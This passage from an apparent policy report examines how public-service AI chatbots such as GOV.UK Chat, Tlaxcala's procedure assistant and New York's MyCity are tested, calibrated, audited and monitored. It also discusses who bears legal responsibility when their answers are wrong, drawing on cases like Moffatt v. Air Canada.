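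### What expert review costs

The Icelandic study of Evrópuvefur gives a rough price for this work. Einarsson and colleagues paid their five student reviewers about €10.45 for each reviewed answer. At that rate, the 551 evaluations cost about €5,758. The same fee gives these illustrative costs for other reviews:

| Aim | Answers | Reviewers' fees |
|---|---|---|
| Show that an error is rarer than 1%, if none appears | 299 | €3,100 |
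| Measure 90% accuracy overall to within 1.6 points | 1,338 | €14,000 |
| Measure 90% accuracy to within 3 points on each of 16 topics | 6,160 | €64,400 |

Tax specialists would charge more than students, and the fees leave out the cost of recruiting reviewers and building the software they use.

A careful review also needs two people for at least some of the answers. In Iceland, only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer. Their agreement was 0.83 on whether an answer had the right scope but only 0.29 on whether it was publishable with minor edits, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GDS requires an accurate answer to meet all the standards of published content, which is a similar overall judgment, so its raters may well have disagreed too.

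### Language models as judges

A developer who adjusts a prompt several times a week cannot collect 1,338 expert ratings after each change. For routine tests, GDS therefore uses a language model to rate the answers, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The model is given the question, the chatbot's answer, either an ideal answer or the retrieved text, and instructions on what to rate. DSIT names four measures: factual precision, factual recall, relevancy and groundedness.

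Judges have several known biases. They tend to rate longer answers higher, and when they compare two answers, the order can affect the verdict. A judge may also give higher ratings to text that resembles its own, which was the worry about the Llama judge in the Portuguese comparison. It may also rely on its memory instead of the reference, as Sun and colleagues saw GPT-4o do.

A judge can also be too strict or too lenient, and this distorts comparisons as well as scores:

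judge's pass rate = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the true share of good answers, s is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f is the share of bad answers that it passes. When Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with human raters on FACTS Grounding, s was 0.83. Their other figures imply that f was about 0.5. Suppose a judge like this one rated two versions of a public-service chatbot:

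| True accuracy | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 79.7% |
| 85% | 78.1% |

If true accuracy fell by five points, the drop would appear to be less than two. With 1,338 test questions, a developer could easily mistake such a small drop for chance.

The remedy is to calibrate the judge against people:

1. Experts rate a few hundred answers, including plenty of bad ones.
2. The judge rates the same answers without access to the experts' verdicts.
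3. The developers calculate s and f separately, read the disagreements and revise the judge's instructions.
4. They test the revised judge on new answers that experts have rated, because the revised instructions may suit only the first set.

Once s and f are known, the developers can also correct the score using a = (pass rate − f) / (s − f). For the first row of the table, this gives (0.797 − 0.5) / 0.33 = 0.9. The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and f, and it becomes very unstable when the two are close together. GDS has not published how well its judge agrees with its experts.

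### Checks in ordinary code

Some errors are simple enough for ordinary software to catch. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes a chatbot for the Mexican state of Tlaxcala that covers 1,143 official procedures. Each procedure has one record, with separate fields for details such as cost, requirements and the office to visit.

Cruz Degante both designed the system and wrote the study, so the results warrant some caution. Two analysts who had not worked on the software audited the live answers, but they belong to the public bodies that run the service.

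The chatbot handled 380 questions between 15 February and 15 April 2026, and 340 of its replies (89%) came from fixed templates. The software fills each template by copying fields from the record, so it cannot invent a fee. The 89% figure overstates how many people got an answer, because 78 of the template replies asked for clarification or declined the question, and another 64 came from a component that offers a choice between similar procedures. After one kind of clarification menu, 16 of 30 people never replied.

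A small language model, Qwen2.5 3B, wrote the other 40 replies. Before the user sees such a reply, the software extracts every amount of money and checks that the same figure occurs in the retrieved record:

fees in the answer ⊆ figures in the record

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. If the record gives a fee of 350 pesos and the model writes 450, the software discards the answer and sends the template. In a separate test, the rule caught all 40 wrong amounts that Cruz Degante had planted and raised no false alarms on 40 clean answers.

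Nothing triggered the rule during live use, and the auditors found no invented fees in the 40 generated answers. Forty answers are too few to show that such errors are rare, because the true rate could be as high as 8.8% (the exact two-sided 95% limit, 1 − 0.025^(1/40)). The one-sided limit, which corresponds to the 299-answer rule, is 7.2%. At 40 generated answers in eight weeks, the service would need more than a year to collect 299.

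The rule also cannot tell whether a figure is the right one for the question. Cruz Degante points out three ways in which a wrong fee can pass:

- **The model mixes up two fees in the same record.** If a new licence costs 350 pesos and a renewal costs 200, the rule accepts either figure for either service.
- **The search finds the wrong record.** This happened with 2 of 40 audited answers and with 8.5% of 130 test questions about procedures that the chatbot covers.
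- **The record is out of date.** The old fee in the answer then matches the old fee in the record.

The same would be true of GOV.UK Chat. Its developers could easily check that every amount in an answer appears in the retrieved guide. But the guide to the Winter Fuel Payment contains both £200 and £300, so an answer that wrongly promised £300 to a single pensioner of 70 would pass. Much of GOV.UK also consists of explanations with many conditions, which are harder to fit into templates than a list of fees and offices.

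Tlaxcala's audits also show how agreement figures can make a judge look better than it is. A small language model rated two samples of 40 answers and agreed with the human auditors on 37 and 36 of them. But the auditors had found 38 and 37 of the answers fully faithful, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them slightly more often. Agreement scores corrected for chance, 0.84 and 0.78, suggest that the model did recognise some faulty answers, but this evidence is weak because the two samples contained at most five.

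### Why every change needs new tests

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, search settings and pages. Each of these can change separately.

Before switching to a new model version, the deployer has to repeat the whole set of tests, including those for abstention and speed, because a newer model can be worse at grounding its answers in sources, as GPT-5.1 was on FACTS Grounding. DSIT's record for the 2025 pilot lists an exact version of Claude Sonnet 4, dated 14 May 2025 in its identifier, which prevents an unannounced switch to a newer one. However, GDS built the system so that it could upgrade the model, and it will have good reasons to do so.

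GOV.UK Chat's index updates automatically whenever a department edits a page, so the chatbot's answers can change even when no developer has changed the chatbot. The ideal answers in the test set do not update automatically, so a correct answer can fail an outdated test. For example, someone born in January 1960 qualifies for the Winter Fuel Payment under the current guide but not under the previous winter's rules. A chatbot that correctly told them they qualify would fail a test from that winter.

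A deployer can prevent this by storing the address of the official page with every test question. The message that updates the index could then also rerun the related tests and alert whoever maintains the ideal answers. If an editor mistyped a threshold, a test would fail within minutes, and a person could decide whether the page or the ideal answer was wrong. Tlaxcala's chatbot has a simpler safeguard for answers it stores for reuse. It links each one to a digital fingerprint of the record, and stored answers expire after 14 days regardless.

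Changing a prompt or search step can improve some results and worsen others. Tlaxcala's developers had a language model expand vague questions into more official wording before the search. On questions about procedures that the chatbot covered, the right record came first 87.7% of the time, up from 84.6%. But the share of out-of-scope questions that the chatbot correctly declined fell from 68.6% to 58.6%, because the new wording made them look like questions about state procedures. Testing only the covered procedures would have missed this drop. A list of terms for matters outside the state's powers later raised the share correctly declined to 77.1%.

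Even a minor technical change can affect which news outlets a chatbot cites. Einarsson and colleagues found that, in the Icelandic answers the students reviewed, readers of the cited Icelandic outlets leaned to the right of the population by 17 percentage points. In the source-list experiment, which differed mainly in citation format, the readers' political leaning matched the population's.

The best way to compare two versions is to give both the same questions and count the answers that changed. On Tlaxcala's 200 test questions, the finished system got 173 right and a simpler one that could only answer or refuse got 153. The gain of 20 is the 33 questions that only the finished system got right minus the 13 that only the simpler one did. Those 13 deserve more attention than the average score because thousands of people could ask one of them.

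Developers should also run each question several times, because the same version can give different answers. A chatbot that gets a question right 80% of the time will usually pass a single test, but it will pass five in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its analysis of 22 questions found many reliable answers, but also outdated figures presented as current and rules from one part of the UK presented as applying everywhere.

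### Checking live answers

In the seven weeks after the quiet release of GOV.UK Chat in March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service reports "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gives no figure. If the pilot's rates applied to 15,000 in-scope questions, about 1,320 answers would have been inaccurate or incomplete (15,000 × 0.88 × 0.10). The real number depends on how many questions were outside the chatbot's scope.

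Monitoring software can help staff find some of these answers, but the flagged answers are not typical, so staff also need to review a random sample to estimate how common errors are. The system in the 2025 pilot kept questions and answers for 12 months, so staff can draw the sample from those records.

A tool can do worse in daily use than in its pilot. The Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for its caseworkers. During the pilot, the department removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that spot checks after the pilot found a higher error rate, and that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The group campaigns against these tools, and summarising an interview is a different task from answering a citizen's question. The precision of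 a check also depends on the number of summaries reviewed, which the 0.3% figure alone doesn't show. It would mean 300 summaries out of 100,000, enough for a useful estimate, but only 30 out of 10,000.

Public bodies can measure a chatbot's accuracy even when it has a very large number of users. People have asked Canada's Charlie more than 18 million questions, and the revenue agency says it cannot readily determine exactly how many questions its newer AI chatbot has answered correctly. The agency can estimate accuracy from a random sample without an exact count. If the chatbot is right about 90% of the time, a sample of 1,338 answers will measure its accuracy to within about 1.6 percentage points, whether it has answered 15,000 questions or 18 million.

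## Who is responsible when an official chatbot is wrong

Testing cannot remove every error, so some people will act on a wrong answer from an official chatbot. They usually bear the loss, even if they could not have recognised the mistake.

### How checking passes to the user

GOV.UK Chat opens with a warning and links to its sources, which leaves part of the checking to users. DSIT lists the warning, the links and testing as its response to the risk of inaccurate answers. Under "Appeals and review", DSIT describes no procedure and says that the chatbot only summarises guidance and does not make or assist any decisions.

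Advisers give users similar instructions. LITRG recommends reading the whole answer, following the links and taking a screenshot, and reminds taxpayers that they are responsible for complying with the rules. But *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, quotes the government's launch announcement as promising "instant, clear and reliable answers", and anyone who believes that promise has little reason to check.

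### How often people check

Some of the best evidence on whether people open cited sources comes from ordinary web searches. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on only 1% of visits. People with a question about tax or benefits have more at stake than the average searcher, so they probably check more often, but they would have to check far more often to make much difference:

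errors that remain = e × (1 − o × n)

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a quarter of users open the source, and 80% of those who open it notice the error. Checking then reduces the share of users who believe a wrong answer from 10% to 8%. To halve that share, more than 60% of users would have to open the source, assuming 80% of them still notice the error.

Noticing an error can be harder than opening a link, particularly when the answer leaves out a condition the user has never heard of. The volunteers tested by Liu and colleagues got about 7% of the questions wrong even though they were looking for an answer from scratch. Someone who has just read a confident "No" may search the official page less carefully.

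### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City opened its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

On 29 March 2024, The Markup, which investigates technology, and the local newsroom THE CITY revealed that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. According to its answers, employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Liu and colleagues also mention answers that owners could fire employees who report harassment and that restaurants could safely serve cheese bitten by a rat.

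Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. A city spokesperson told Engadget that the site already labeled it a pilot and encouraged users to double-check its responses. Within days of the investigation, the city made its warning more prominent and added that people should not use the answers as legal or professional advice. But when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it replied that they could. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to leave it online "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

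The city later improved some answers, and in March 2025 it extended the chatbot to general city services. Nine months later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still unreliable. When auditors asked the same question about business waste twice, it first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

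The technology office that ran the chatbot claimed an accuracy of more than 95%. The auditors recalculated this from the number of questions asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They also disagreed with the office about user ratings. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The negative ratings were 71% of all ratings but about 2.3% of questions, and the office preferred to count by question. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, and a shopkeeper who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

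The auditors recommended structured tests to find the chatbot's weaknesses. The office replied that it already ran such tests, but supplied only a one-page summary from 2023 as evidence. It also had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. This makes the beta label a weak excuse for errors, because the label usually implies that a finished version is coming.

A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and soon said that cutting the chatbot could save money. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, as The Markup reported in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

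### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In March 2024, shortly before the investigation appeared, New York's commissioner for small business services praised the chatbot at a panel discussion. He also mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer had led to a legal claim. "That can't happen to government," he said. He was talking about losing the public's trust, but governments are also harder to sue over wrong advice.

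Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. It replied that they could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after the journey. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

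In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them misleading information, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. The tribunal rejected each of the airline's main defences:

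| Air Canada's argument | The tribunal's answer |
|---|---|
| It was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot | The chatbot is part of the website, and the airline is responsible for everything on it |
| Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page | Customers should not have to check one part of a website against another |
| Its contract terms protected it | The airline did not produce the terms, so it had not proved this |

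The second answer is awkward for any deployer that relies on source links, because the airline's chatbot had linked Moffatt to the right page. But the third answer leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline. The tribunal also based the duty of care on the relationship between a business and its customer, and someone asking a government for free guidance has no such relationship. The ruling is also a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts.

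### Wrong advice from the US government

In the United States, people can rarely hold the federal government to wrong advice. In the leading case, Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), a former Navy welder named Charles Richmond asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff gave him a rule that Congress had replaced in 1982. He followed it, earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

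The Supreme Court ruled against him. Under the Constitution, only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury, so an employee's mistake cannot entitle anyone to money that the law denies them. The same reasoning would apply if the mistake came from a chatbot. In Gizmodo's example, a chatbot wrongly tells a taxpayer they can deduct a business expense. The taxpayer cannot force the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, to accept the deduction.

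That example comes from an article on the work of Leigh Osofsky, a law professor who has studied automated guidance with her colleague Joshua Blank. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) describes their research on such tools across the federal government from 2019 to 2023. They use "simplexity" for official explanations that make the law sound clear and simple without highlighting its complexity or actually simplifying it. The GOV.UK page on the £35,000 threshold, which leaves out the exception, is a good British example.

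Simplexity is hard to avoid, since few people want to read the full law. But anyone who relies on the simple version bears the risk that the full law differs. Many of the officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed did not see a serious problem, partly because they thought the tools only provided "information" and were not a source of law (The Regulatory Review's *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance*). They are right about the tools' legal status, but millions of people use these tools to find out what the law requires.

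In June 2022, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, adopted 20 recommendations based on this research, covering the tools' design and management, accessibility, transparency and reliance. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) warns that guidance that seems personal may lead people to rely on it too much. The study behind the recommendations proposed that chatbots tell users they are not talking to a human and that the answers are not legally binding. This would make the risk clearer, but users would still bear it.

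### Relying on official guidance in the UK

British courts sometimes hold a public body to its own statements under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. In tax, the usual test comes from a 1990 case brought by MFK Underwriting Agents. The taxpayer must have disclosed all the relevant facts, and the tax authority's statement must have been "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification".

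General guidance can meet this test in principle. In 2011, the Supreme Court considered a claim by Robert Gaines-Cooper and other taxpayers who had relied on an official booklet about tax residence. The court accepted that such a booklet could bind the tax authority, but the taxpayers lost because the booklet, read as a whole, had not clearly promised the treatment they wanted.

It would probably be hard for an answer from GOV.UK Chat to pass this test. A court might well read the answer together with the warning that it could be wrong and the linked guidance, which often contains the condition the answer left out. HMRC could also argue that it never made the statement, because the Government Digital Service runs the chatbot while HMRC collects the tax.

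Penalties are decided separately from the tax owed. Suppose the person who gave a house to their sister owed £20,000 in capital gains tax but never reported it, because the chatbot had answered that no tax would arise. They would still owe the £20,000, plus interest. For a failure to notify that was not deliberate, HMRC can also charge a penalty of up to 30% of the tax, here £6,000, unless the person had a reasonable excuse. If they had instead made a mistake in a tax return, they would avoid a penalty by showing that they had taken reasonable care.

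The screenshot that LITRG recommends could support either defence, though the taxpayer would still owe the tax. It may also be the only surviving record, because the 2025 version of GOV.UK Chat stored conversations for 12 months and HMRC can normally claim unpaid tax for at least four years after the end of the tax year.

A tribunal might still ask why the person did not follow the link. The stronger the chatbot's warning, the harder it may be for the person to argue that relying on the answer alone was reasonable, even though the warning is intended to protect users.

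### What auditors found at US agencies

Individuals can seldom recover their losses, so it matters greatly whether anyone else checks the service. Three recent US audits examined how official bots were managed, but only one tested the answers.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reviews the use of AI across the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In June 2025, the IRS had 11 voice bots and two chatbots for the public. They handled more than 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025. Meanwhile, the team that oversees AI at the IRS lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors.

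The Government Accountability Office made eight recommendations, and the IRS agreed with all of them. They include identifying missing skills, planning how to fill the gaps, improving the agency's AI inventory and linking each project to its goals. The audit was not designed to measure how often the bots answered correctly.

The inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) tested one of the chatbots, which serves people who owe tax or have not filed a return. It gives prewritten responses instead of generating them, but it did not always give useful replies. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports that 29 of the 206 conversation paths tested contained responses that needed improvement, such as broken links. The chatbot also failed to recognise, or answered inadequately, 44 of 53 search terms, and displayed computer code for some of them.

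The IRS had never assessed this chatbot's accuracy. At the end of each session, the chatbot asked users whether the information had helped and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service", but officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. The statistics for the connected live chat, in which staff answer, were unreliable. One employee appeared to be handling 603 conversations at once, although the system allowed only three.

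The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) made nine recommendations, including checks on the data, performance standards and space for written comments, and the IRS agreed with all of them. The IRS does have some survey results, in which 80% of taxpayers found its chatbots unhelpful, according to MeriTalk's coverage of a report to Congress by the National Taxpayer Advocate.

The Social Security Administration's phone line includes a bot that answers 74 common questions. Automated services handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 financial year, up from about 300,000 the year before. After a senator asked about waiting times, the agency's inspector general audited its telephone statistics and confirmed that the published figures were accurate (SSA OIG, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, 2025). Those figures measure calls and waiting times,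 so they don't show whether the bot's answers were right.

The agency's survey has a similar gap. Of the callers who responded, 87% said the first call had resolved their issue, but people who dealt only with the automated service could not take the survey. The agency collects their feedback through its website instead and says it reviews transcripts of automated calls. An audit of those transcripts would be more informative than another count of calls.

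### Transparency duties

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. The requirement comes from government policy, not an act of Parliament. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat gives a contact address and names the supplier, the model, the main risks and the post of the senior official responsible.

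The record describes a four-week test with up to 2,000 users, so it is a poor guide to a service that is now open to everyone with the app. DSIT writes that the chatbot was "beating industry standards" without naming the standards or giving scores. A more useful record would include current error rates by topic and a way to report a wrong answer.

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI systems every year, with some exceptions. The Government Accountability Office found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's internal inventory did not explain how the system was supposed to benefit the agency. Eleven projects entered the inventory a year or more after they began.

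Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. This covers public-service chatbots such as the one on gov.pt. The Act has much stricter rules for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether someone is entitled to benefits, but an amendment has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027. A chatbot that only explains the conditions for a benefit would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decided whether a particular person met them could.

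None of these duties makes an answer more accurate or compensates someone who relied on a wrong one. A user who knows that they are talking to a machine, which company supplied it and who is responsible for it may still have no way to tell that its answer leaves out a condition.

### Whether a disclaimer is fair

There is a good case for disclaimers on free, general guidance. A chatbot doesn't know the user's full circumstances, so it cannot guarantee an answer that depends on them. If public bodies had to pay for every mistake, they might withdraw their chatbots or make them refuse most questions. Holding a government to wrong advice can also be unfair to others, because two people with the same income should owe the same tax even if one of them received a wrong answer.

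The case for holding the deployer responsible is that an official service invites people to rely on it. It carries the government's name, responds to the user's own situation and, in the case of GOV.UK Chat, was launched with a promise of reliable answers. Many people use it because they find the official pages difficult, so telling them to check those pages sends them back to the problem they were trying to avoid. The deployer is also better placed to prevent errors, because it can correct an answer for everyone at once, while each user can check only their own.

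The objection becomes stronger if people have nobody else to ask. In *Automating Federal Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky discuss proposals by the Trump administration to replace many federal workers, including the staff who answer questions about student loans, with automated systems. The British government has promised to keep its helplines open for those who need them, but ICAEW notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot will add to other forms of contact or replace them.

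A disclaimer is fairest when the error depends on something only the user knew. A pensioner who doesn't mention their savings interest has some responsibility for checking the answer. A disclaimer is much less fair when the chatbot gets the general rule wrong. The person giving a house to their sister had no reason to suspect that the market-value rule existed, and the public body was responsible for explaining it.

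A tax authority could reflect this difference, without giving up any tax, by announcing that it will not penalize anyone who described their situation accurately and followed the official chatbot's answer in good faith. The IRS took a step in this direction in 2021, when it announced that it would consider reasonable reliance on its published FAQs in deciding certain penalties. Because a chatbot's answers vary from one user to the next, the deployer would also need to give each user a dated copy of the conversation.
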